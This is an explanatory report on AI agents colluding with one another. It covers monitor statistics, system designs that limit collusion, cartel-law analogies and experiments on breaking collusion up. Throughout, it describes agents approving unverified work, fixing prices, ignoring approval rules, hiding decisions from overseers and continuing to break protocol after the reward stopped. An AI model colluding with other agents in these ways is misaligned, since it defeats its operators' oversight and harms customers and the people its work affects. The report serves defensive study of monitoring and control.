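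False alarms also add up when a monitor checks the same agent repeatedly. If each harmless reply has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and the chances are independent, an agent that writes 20 harmless replies has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Raghav found that stopping an agent at every alarm would halt most harmless episodes, and that a second check of the text did not solve this problem.

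Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit the total chance of a false alarm. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each round, it multiplies the score by the probability of the new evidence under collusion divided by its probability under honest behaviour, both given the earlier evidence. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. An honest group then has at most a 1% chance of causing an alarm, however long the monitor runs. If every round's evidence is three times as likely under collusion, the score passes 100 in the fifth round, at 243. The guarantee depends on knowing how honest agents behave, which may differ from task to task, and Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method at scale.

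A second, independent check would also help. If it were as accurate as the monitor in the worked example, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of confirmed alarms would be real. But two AI systems may make the same mistakes, as METR's analysis agents did when studying the July 2026 transcripts. A person who examines different evidence is therefore a better second check.

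Alarms cannot reveal what the monitor misses, so the operator also has to review some of the interactions it did not flag. In the worked example, 10 collusive cases remain among 9,415 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 would have only about a 28% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, people would need to review about 2,400.

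## Designing a system that makes collusion hard

No monitor catches everything, so an operator also needs to limit what a coalition of agents could achieve undetected. Much of this depends on how the builder sets up the system, starting with whether it needs agents at all. Reid and colleagues recommend checking whether a fixed sequence of language-model steps could do the job instead. A step that can't choose its own actions is of little use to a coalition.

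### Which agents may communicate

A builder can list which pairs of agents need to exchange information and block communication between all others. For the permitted pairs, Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, which are forms with fixed fields in place of free text. An agent that sorts insurance claims would pass on only a claim number, a date and an amount, which leaves little room to propose a deal.

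Forms can also improve the agents' work. In one of the report's examples, an assistant asks a booking agent in plain prose for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, it would have seen the empty fields and asked about them.

The drawback is that an agent can't pass on a problem that no field covers. A comment box that only a human reads would partly solve this. Forms also can't prevent tacit collusion, which needs no messages. Agents might still hide signals in the values they are allowed to send.

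The builder can make tacit collusion harder by restricting what agents see. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which container shipping companies announced future price rises. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding intentions, which left each company less sure what its rivals would do. Similarly, the builder can have agents submit bids or verdicts before they see anyone else's.

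### Who controls scarce resources

Coalitions in the hospital simulation by Nakamura and colleagues could do more damage when they included the agent that controlled supplies. A builder can divide such a resource between two agents, or have an ordinary program allocate it by a fixed rule. If it is divided, one agent may run out while the other has plenty left.

An agent that lacks permission for an action can ask one that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates, and rechecking permission at every sensitive action. An agent allowed to spend $500 then can't authorise another to spend $5,000. These limits fail if several agents share a login, because the system can't identify which of them is acting.

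### What agents remember

Agents can return favours only if they remember them or can look them up. Starting each job with a blank memory makes a long relationship more like a series of single rounds. When Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a fresh agent, the new agent always began by following the rule.

However, an agent without memory also forgets which suppliers deliver late. The operator can give it a factual record that a person or program maintains and that excludes other agents' comments.

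Agents may also use shared files as a substitute for memory. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called AI Village, in which an agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent created an empty file with a matching name, and others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. This was a shared mistake rather than collusion, but colluding agents could preserve their plans in the same way. The builder therefore has to control what agents can write to shared storage and record who wrote each file and on what evidence.

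### Whether agents share a model

Running agents on different models should make it harder for them to coordinate without communicating. Cahyono cites research in which models that could not communicate converged on the same choice more often when they came from the same family. But different models can still share weaknesses. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

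Diversity seems to help less when agents can talk or when the same reward pushes them all towards the same behaviour. Lee's pricing markets with mixed models were not reliably less collusive than those with a single model, and the AI Village agents came from more than one company. Cahyono also replaced one colluder with a fresh agent running a different model while the reward continued, and collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

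Collusion returned in 13 of the 30 runs that paired GPT-6-Luna with Gemini, but in 56 of the 60 that included DeepSeek, so a builder should test the exact combination of models. Using different models also means more maintenance for the operator and may leave a weaker model as the checker.

### How each agent is rewarded

If every agent on a team earns points for each completed order, a checker loses points by rejecting one. The operator can instead reward the checker for accurate verdicts supported by evidence, as Luo and colleagues do in their training method. Separate rewards can make agents less willing to help each other, so the operator may need to reward some kinds of help directly.

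Reid and colleagues advise keeping monitors' scores and the content of agents' messages out of any training reward, because agents could learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to collude. This advice rules out subtracting points whenever a monitor suspects collusion.

### Contracts that remove the gain from colluding

Economists have designed rules under which agents have nothing to gain by colluding. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) illustrates this with a buyer who needs one item from either of two suppliers. Each supplier privately knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer values the item at more than 2.

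In one common type of auction, the lower bidder wins and is paid the higher bid. If the suppliers compete, each bids its own cost and the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If they collude, the loser bids 1, so the buyer pays 1.

Under Che and Kim's rules, the lower bidder still does the job, but the buyer always pays exactly 2/3, and pays it to the losing bidder. The loser then pays the winner whatever the winner bid. If the suppliers compete, one with cost c does best to bid

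1/2 + c/3.

Suppose the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, so the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The buyer pays 0.67 to the second supplier, which passes 0.60 to the first and keeps 0.07. The first supplier makes a profit of 0.30.

The suppliers together always receive 2/3 minus the cost of doing the job. They can't increase the 2/3, and the cheaper supplier is already doing the work, so they gain nothing by colluding.

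In other cases, the buyer's best arrangement does not maximise the total gain, so colluders would want to change it. Che and Kim prove that, in a wide range of settings, colluders still can't profit from changing it. The coalition would have to pay its members to reveal their private information, and the buyer's fixed share leaves too little money for that.

The method depends on assumptions that AI agents may not meet. The suppliers must be indifferent to risk and able to absorb losses. For example, with costs of 0.8 and 0.9, the loser receives 0.67 but must pay 0.77. An agent with no money of its own can only lose points or something else it values. Everyone must also know how likely each cost is, since the buyer needs this to set the fixed payment.

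The suppliers must also decide separately whether to take part. If both suppliers' costs are above 2/3, which happens one time in nine, the pair loses money whatever it bids and would do better to refuse the contract together. The follow-up paper *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) shows that the buyer can still get the best result if at least one bidder is outside the coalition.

Shared information is a particular problem for copies of one model. When one agent's private information helps predict another's, Che and Kim's method fails with only two agents, though it usually works with three or more. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, found that preventing collusion in a public-good setting with correlated information makes the outcome less efficient.

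Even when the method works, it protects what the buyer receives but not the buyer's influence over how the agents do the job. That may be enough for a company that only wants parts at a fixed price, but a hospital also needs a say in which patients its agents move.

### Which decisions wait for a human

Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as paying into a new bank account, should require a person's approval. Telling the agents to ask first is not enough, because they can agree to ignore the instruction or accept each other's permission instead, as some did in July 2026. Cahyono cites market experiments in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt, but worked when the system enforced it.

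To enforce the rule, the builder can give the bank login to a separate program that acts only on an approval the person sends directly. The agents must have no way to edit this program or issue approvals themselves. Each approval should cover one exact order, so that any later change to the order cancels the approval. If the person does not reply, the program should do nothing, or agents could get their way by waiting. If coding agents maintain the program, a human has to control their updates too.

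Requiring human approval for everything would defeat the purpose, because reviewers would not have time to check each request. Suppose a manager receives 200 purchase orders a day and needs 15 minutes to review one properly. In an eight-hour day, the manager has only 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to check it. The manager will approve most orders on trust, and each extra request leaves less time for the others.

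Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload. If requests exceed the cap, the operator should slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Automatic rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo. The operator can put known bad orders into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers need the power to stop work and roll it back, and should make some decisions entirely themselves to keep up their skills.

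### Redesigning a purchasing team

Suppose a company has three AI agents that handle purchasing. The buying agent chooses a supplier and writes the order, the checking agent compares the order with the quotes and the budget, and the payment agent pays the invoice. They run on the same model, share a workspace and a bank login, and earn points for each completed order. One manager is supposed to approve all 200 orders a day.

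The redesign gives the bank login to an ordinary program called the gate. Only the gate can send an order to a supplier, because the company may owe money as soon as the supplier accepts. Suppliers send their quotes and invoices to a store that agents can read but not change.

The gate sends an order only after all three agents have approved it under separate logins. It pays an invoice only if the invoice matches the order and warehouse staff have recorded the delivery. The agents communicate through forms and start each order without memories of earlier ones, but any of them can send a concern directly to the manager. The checking agent runs on a different model and earns points for accurate verdicts, including on planted faults, but not for the number of orders completed.

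| Colluding pair | What they could do before | What stops them now |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and checking agents | Approve an overpriced order | The payment agent sees the original quotes, and the gate sends any price over 5% above the lowest quote to the manager |
| Buying and payment agents | Skip the check | The gate needs the checking agent's approval |
| Checking and payment agents | Pay for goods nobody ordered | The gate needs the buying agent's order and a delivery record |

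All three agents could still collude, so the manager also reviews some orders. Suppose 12 orders a day are above $5,000, come from a new supplier or exceed the price limit. The manager reviews all 12 and 8 of the other 188, chosen at random. Reviewing these 20 orders takes five hours.

If the coalition overprices one ordinary order a day, the manager has a 4.3% chance of reviewing it that day and a 58% chance of reviewing at least one overpriced order in 20 working days. If the manager recognises only half of the overpriced orders, the chance of finding one in that time falls to 35%. However, the coalition can overcharge by at most about $240 per order without triggering a review, so the company would lose less than $5,000 over the 20 days.

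These figures assume that the quotes are competitive and that the agents can't avoid the $5,000 limit by splitting a large order. The gate should therefore add up recent orders from each supplier. For each sampled order, the manager should also request a quote from a supplier that the buying agent did not invite.

### What the operator loses by restricting cooperation

The redesigned team would probably be slower. The buying agent can no longer explain in a sentence why the cheapest supplier is unsuitable, and the agents can't build up experience together. Restrictions can also block cooperation that the operator wants, such as the private message one agent in *Colosseum* used to avoid duplicating a partner's work. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents penalized for coordination in general may become too cautious to cooperate even when it would help.

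A rough calculation can show whether the restrictions are worthwhile. If they add $2 to each of 50,000 orders a year, they cost $100,000 a year. If a successful coalition would cost the company $1 million, the restrictions have to lower the yearly chance of one by at least 10 percentage points to pay for themselves. That may be too much to expect for office supplies. The case is stronger for hospital medicines, where a bad order could also harm patients.

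The operator can lose less time and quality by applying strict rules only where agents can do serious harm. For example, agents could discuss possible suppliers freely as long as the gate controls the orders. The operator could run the same sample of orders with and without a restriction to measure how much it slows the work and lowers its quality.

### Whether more capable agents would cooperate anyway

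The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than humans. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates the case, arguing that a builder can choose conditions that make collusion fragile. The builder can use many systems with different histories and opposing tasks, limit their communication, and give them no memory of earlier problems. Some systems propose plans and others compete to find faults in them, while humans make the choice.

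Many of these measures are good engineering anyway, since competing proposals and independent critics improve results. Drexler's argument requires only that some workable arrangement exist, so showing that one design fails does not refute it.

Drexler's case is strongest when a single honest critic can expose a bad plan. If ten critics each have an independent 20% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If the critics are copies that always make the same choice, that chance stays at 20%.

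In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that giving systems different goals will not stop them from colluding if they are intelligent enough. Suppose one system designs a machine and another, with a different goal, checks it for danger. The designer could commit to sharing half of everything it gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better to accept. The two don't need to have met before or to exchange a message, so limits on memory and communication might not prevent the collusion.

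Humans could not join such a deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Yudkowsky therefore expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and not with humanity. An operator could reward the checker for reporting, but would have to offer more than the designer's half share. Giving the two systems opposing goals may not be enough either, because both might still prefer a deal to being shut down.

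Drexler could reply that the designer would have to win over every critic, including any it does not know about. Yudkowsky's version of the deal also requires the checker to verify the designer's commitment, which *AGI Ruin* itself says is beyond human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument therefore implies little about what current agents will do, and their failure to make such deals would not refute it.

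The July 2026 incident does not settle the dispute either, because it happened mostly under conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier. The group was large, but its members ran on very few models, shared an open message board and interacted over many rounds, and one agent could not stop the attack by refusing.

A better test would repeat the same arrangement of designers and critics with each new generation of models. Researchers could plant a dangerous flaw, let the designer offer the critics a deal, and record how often at least one critic reports the flaw. Drexler's argument implies that reports will remain common as models improve, provided the critics are diverse and their communication is limited, while Yudkowsky's implies that reports will become rare once models can reliably verify each other's commitments.

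Researchers could also directly test how well a model predicts whether another developer's model will keep a promise. A steady rise in accuracy would support Yudkowsky's concern before any deals appeared. Frequent reports from critic models would be weaker evidence for Drexler's view, because a model that recognised the test might report a flaw it would otherwise have let through.

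## Using penalties, rewards for reporting and the law

Competition authorities can rarely design the markets they police, so they depend more on punishing cartels and persuading their members to confess. They developed these methods for companies, which keep the same identity for years and care about losing money, but an AI agent won't necessarily do either.

### Which cartel tools carry over

Idowu and colleagues sort the tools into five groups and propose a version of each for agents.

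| Tool | Use against human cartels | Version for agents | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans on bidding | Lower scores, loss of tools or memory, exclusion from the market | It may be unclear which agent to punish, and an altered copy can replace it |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first member to confess | A reward for the first agent to hand over evidence | False reports, and agents that don't know they are colluding |
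| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical screening, inspections | Full logs, random audits, replays with communication cut off | Similar agents may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new competitors | Limits on what agents see, regular arrival of new agents | The limits also hinder useful cooperation |
| Governance | Outside observers, staff rotation | Separate teams to build and oversee agents, staged release | People can't review millions of interactions, and AI overseers might join in |

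Copying agents weakens any tool that relies on their records. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that replaces a punished "Model A" with "Model A.1", which differs by 1% and starts with a clean reputation. A market's organiser can avoid this problem by penalising the company that runs the agent. An operator that punishes its own agents has no reason to cheat in this way, but if it replaces an agent, the new one may behave exactly like the old one.

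Responsibility for collusion is harder to assign among AI agents than in a human cartel. Investigators can often trace a cartel's decision to particular people, but agents may collude because of training they all share or the way they react to each other. An authority can avoid looking for a culprit by penalising outcomes, such as prices above a set level, but it will then sometimes punish agents that did nothing wrong.

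New competitors can break up a cartel even if no one is penalized. Before 2012, France's three mobile operators avoided selling cheap plans. After a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market, each of them launched a low-cost brand. Adding new agents to a group may have a similar effect, but only if the new agents don't learn to collude too, which they often did in Cahyono's experiments.

The tools can also interfere with each other. If an operator restricts communication to prevent deals between agents, an agent may have no way to report one. A direct channel to a human, as in the redesigned purchasing team, avoids this.

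### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* tested whether penalties work better than instructions. Agents ran two firms that each sold the same two products, in the market where Lin and colleagues had seen agents divide the products between them. In that market, one firm makes the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and its rival has the opposite costs. If the firms together make Q units of a product, its price is

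P = 100 − Q/2.

With these numbers, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other when they compete, and earns about $1,444 a round. If both firms give up their costlier products, each makes 60 units of its cheaper one and earns $1,800. The agents could not message each other, but they could see past output, prices and profits.

The experiment compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production to raise prices. The prompts also included a warning that the agents' decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to an agent that ignored the ban.

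In the third, a program checked the public market figures every round and penalised firms under a published set of rules. It looked for firms that changed output together, stayed suspiciously similar, specialised in one product or dominated a product. A first offence brought a warning, and further offences brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A persistent offender could be suspended from the market for several rounds. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. Before each decision, both agents saw a notice with their own status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover.

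Each run received a collusion score from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialised and dominated their products than competing firms would. With the costs above, a firm reaches level 4 if it makes more than about five units of its cheaper product for each unit of the other, compared with fewer than two for a competing firm.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
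| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at level 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs at level 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at level 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Firms' total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

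The written ban had no reliable effect. The average score was 0.08 lower with the ban than with no rule, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.23 to 0.39 for the reduction. The ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rules lowered the score for all three models tested (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and for all three mixed pairs.

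Reading the enforced rules was not enough to make these agents obey them. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round.

The size of the fines helps explain why they worked. A fine deters a selfish agent once the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it has to be imposed at least 56% of the time to deter collusion, while a 100% fine has to be imposed only 20% of the time.

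The experiment does not show that the fines alone improved the collusion score. The notices also told agents to "diversify across commodities" and counted their rounds of good behaviour, so clearer instructions and regular feedback may have helped. Sending the same notices without fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The score also used the same measures that were used to police the agents, so they could have improved it without competing harder on price. Profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop was the fines themselves. The study covered only two firms, which could not communicate with each other.

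An operator should not count a written ban as a safeguard until it has run its own agents with and without one. The effect of a ban can be hard to predict even for a single model. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a simple instruction not to collude made GPT-5-mini agents charge barely more than cost, while the longer ban here either had no effect on the same model or made it collude more. Enforced rules can work even when an agent doesn't follow the ban, but only if the penalty takes away something the agent is trying to get. These agents were trying to maximise profit because their prompt told them to.

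### How leniency breaks a cartel

Leniency works by making cartel members afraid that another member will confess first. The first to confess and hand over evidence avoids a fine, while the others are still fined. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for a price cartel. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Several other members received smaller reductions, which depended partly on how early they cooperated.

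Suppose each of two firms expects to gain 30 million from continuing a cartel. The authority has a 10% chance of finding it unaided, and the fine is 100 million. If both firms stay silent, each expects to gain 30 − 10 = 20 million. If only one confesses, it gains nothing but avoids the fine, while the other pays 100 million. If both rush to confess, each has a 50% chance of being first and avoiding the fine, so each expects to lose 50 million.

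Let s be the chance that the other firm confesses. Staying silent is better only if

20(1 − s) − 100s > −50s,

which means that s must be below about 29%. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would pay the full fine, so it would stay silent however little it trusted the other. Leniency can therefore end a cartel that the authority has little chance of finding, provided the members have some reason to distrust each other.

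Two copies of one model may have less reason to report. If each assumes that the other will choose as it does, it compares a gain of 20 from joint silence with a loss of 50 from joint confession, and stays silent. Rewarding only the first report makes this problem worse. The operator may need to forgive and reward every copy that reports, so that reporting together is also better for them than staying silent together.

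Another approach protects an agent that undercuts a price cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule, proposed by Banerjee in 2023, that compensates the first agent to cut its price if the others retaliate with cuts of their own. In the petrol station example, a station would no longer have to keep its price high for fear of a price war. In theory the authority never has to pay, because every agent expects the others to cut their prices and cuts its own at once.

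### What an agent would have to value

Leniency works only if an agent cares about the penalty, believes that the operator will keep its promise of immunity, and wants the reward more than it wants the coalition to succeed. None of the July 2026 agents that METR studied alerted a human, and extra points might have persuaded only those that cared mainly about their own scores to do so.

Rewards for reporting also work only if the agent can recognize that it is colluding. Agents that have drifted into approving each other's work may not report it because they don't recognize it as collusion. An operator can avoid relying on their judgement by asking for facts, such as whether they approved any work without seeing the required log.

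Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might invent evidence, or take turns colluding and reporting, to collect the reward. The operator should therefore reward only reports it can check against records that the agents can't edit, and the reward should not exceed what the agents lose by being caught. An agent that reports may also need anonymity, since other agents could refuse to work with it later.

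A dedicated observer may be more promising than relying on colluding agents to confess. Idowu and colleagues propose "shadow" agents that watch the others, take no part in the work and earn rewards only for finding collusion. A shadow agent gets none of the coalition's gains, but it could still have the same aims as the coalition. Training agents to treat reporting as a duty might also work on those that care little about rewards. Idowu and colleagues' analysis is mainly conceptual, so an operator would need to test any of these schemes by setting up a coalition and seeing which agents report it.

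### When competition law finds an agreement

Competition law protects customers and fair competition, and in cartel cases it usually requires proof that separate firms coordinated. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two petrol stations do not break it merely by watching each other's signs and keeping their prices high, so much of what economists call tacit collusion is legal.

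Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of a full agreement. Firms are still allowed to adapt to what they see their rivals doing. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system messaged travel agencies about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from the message or otherwise showed that they had not taken part.

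In Anthropic's experiment, some pricing agents agreed on minimum prices in a private channel, which would give a prosecutor evidence much like an ordinary cartel's messages. Others matched prices by watching a public board, so there would be no such messages.

### The RealPage case

The best-known US case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The company collected confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases and renewal offers, and used it to suggest prices to all of them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software also had "guardrails" that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

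The US Department of Justice argued that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to share its data and to use the software as designed, knowing that this would align rents. This theory did not depend on a secret deal among the landlords. The department repeated the argument against Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). It said that adopting and using the software was likely to align prices and that landlords understood this.

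No trial has tested that theory against RealPage. The company settled with the department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A court approved settlements in that case too, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

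The government settlement bars RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. The company can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. These limits would do little to stop agents that coordinate by reading public prices.

Other terms protect the landlord's control. RealPage must let landlords reject recommended rents, and software that accepts recommendations automatically must use limits that each landlord has set individually. The purpose is to restore competition between landlords. However, a landlord that accepts every recommendation may have no more influence over rents than before, even with the right to refuse.

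The legal case against competitors who use the same software is weaker when they don't share confidential data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

### California's and New York's laws

Two states have since passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price the method recommends. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

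New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to rented homes. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines and analyses data from several landlords.

Neither law clearly covers rival firms whose separate agents learn to keep prices up. If the agents ran on the same model and read each other's prices, a court might count this as a shared method under California's definition, but the person suing would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. New York's law would not apply to petrol or groceries.

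### Who answers when agents agree unprompted

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. Idowu and colleagues list several parties that might be held responsible instead, including the model's developer, the company that deployed the agent and the platform where the agents interacted, but consider it unsettled who is liable.

The company that deployed the agent is the most likely target in a price-fixing case. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction or control, and hold the firm liable for it. US companies can also be liable for price-fixing by employees they had told not to do it. Courts could extend this reasoning to agents that agree on prices in messages, but it is unclear what in an agent would be equivalent to an employee's intent to make an agreement.

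If the agents exchanged no messages and shared no data, nobody may be liable, because there may be no agreement to attribute to anyone, even though customers pay the same high price as they would if the agents had communicated.

A firm that discovers its agent colluding and lets it continue is in a weaker position than one that did not know. *Eturas* suggests that the firm should object openly and change what the agent does. But if knowing weakens a firm's position, firms have a reason not to read their agents' messages, since they can then more easily say that they did not know. A duty to keep and review those messages would remove that excuse.

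### Laws that protect human control

Competition law does not help an operator whose own agents collude against it. The three agents in the purchasing example work for one company, and neither Section 1 nor Article 101 normally applies to dealings within a single company. The company might have a claim against whoever supplied the agents, depending on its contract.

The human-oversight rules in the EU's AI Act come closer to protecting the operator's control. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Providers must also address people's tendency to trust automated output too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

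These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, says the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

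They also cover only certain uses, such as hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and triaging emergency patients, so they would usually not apply to an agent that buys office supplies or sets petrol prices.

The Act's stated purpose for human oversight is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The operator's control is a means to that end, so the Act makes keeping control a duty rather than a right the operator can enforce against others. Agents could still shut a trained overseer out of a decision by agreeing on what to show the overseer.

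### The European Commission's inquiries

Separate EU rules already require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists loss of human control as one of those risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

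The European Commission may soon use these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over the attack on Hugging Face and three breaches by Anthropic's Claude during testing. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said that it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

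The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed that the Act extends that far. If the lawyers are right, the Act's rules for developers would not cover the largest known case of collusion between AI agents, because it happened during a test.

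## Ending collusion once it has formed

An operator who discovers collusion should stop the agents, save the records, find the cause, clear the agents' memory, fix the cause, test the system, and review the agents' past decisions. The order matters because clearing memory first would destroy evidence of the cause, and restarting the agents before fixing the cause could let them collude again.

Changing the reward or replacing one agent would be quicker. Cahyono tested both in the game where two agents approve each other's work without the required log.

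### Removing the reward

Cahyono let pairs of agents play for a reward until both had accepted unverified work in two episodes, then saved each pair's history. There were 15 pairs from each of three models. Cahyono then resumed each history several times, making a different change each time. The table shows how often both agents then accepted work without the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
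|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop the reward without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop the reward and tell the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine each acceptance 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Replace one agent, keep the reward | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Replace one agent, stop the reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
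| Wipe both memories, keep the reward | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Wipe both memories, stop the reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the behaviour, which then continued without it. After reading that the reward had stopped, one DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept," even though the protocol required it to reject.

Changing the prompt did not help either. Cahyono announced that the reward had stopped and deleted the instruction to maximise reward from GPT-6-Luna's prompt, but the pairs still colluded in 59% of episodes.

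The fine should have worked on an agent that cared only about points, because it cancelled the 10 points earned by a correct acceptance and took 10 for a wrong one, while rejecting never lost any. The agents had only four episodes to notice this and may have needed longer. Naming the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one on the other two models.

### Replacing one agent

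When Cahyono replaced one of the two checking agents and stopped the reward, joint approvals disappeared, but only because the new agent rejected everything. The remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. An operator that counted only joint approvals would miss these approvals and think the problem was gone.

If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. With one original agent remaining, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. The figures for Gemini were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, even when both agents were new.

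Cahyono cites research on Q-learning pricing programs, which are simpler than the language-model agents. Their collusion tends to break down when they meet a new rival, because each has fitted its strategy to the rival it trained with. The language-model agents had instead learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, which they could do with any partner.

A new agent can also set high prices itself. In a small pilot, Cahyono replaced one of two GPT-6-Luna agents that were keeping prices high. This disrupted the old arrangement but didn't make the market competitive. New agents opened near the highest price they were allowed to charge, which was above the monopoly price.

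### Clearing memory and repairing the cause

Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in all 45 pairs once the reward had stopped. With the reward still running, agents learned to collude again after the wipe, and all 15 DeepSeek pairs were doing so within five episodes.

Deleting only part of the agents' records did not reliably end collusion. Cahyono tested three models, deleting either the agents' past messages, their private reflections or the reasons they gave with each verdict. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations. Deleting the private reflections, where one might expect to find bad intentions, left collusion at 66% for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek and 90% for Gemini. The one exception was GPT-6-Luna without its past messages, though deleting past messages had no effect on DeepSeek.

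Deleting the messages in which agents agreed to collude may not end the collusion. Cahyono removed the messages of five Gemini pairs that had started colluding by open agreement, and the pairs kept colluding in 22 of 23 episodes. They had probably restated the agreement elsewhere in their memory.

The other successful response was to fix what had caused the collusion. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through, then planted faulty work. Colluding agents with intact memories accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Agents with wiped memories accepted none, so the faults may have been easy to spot.

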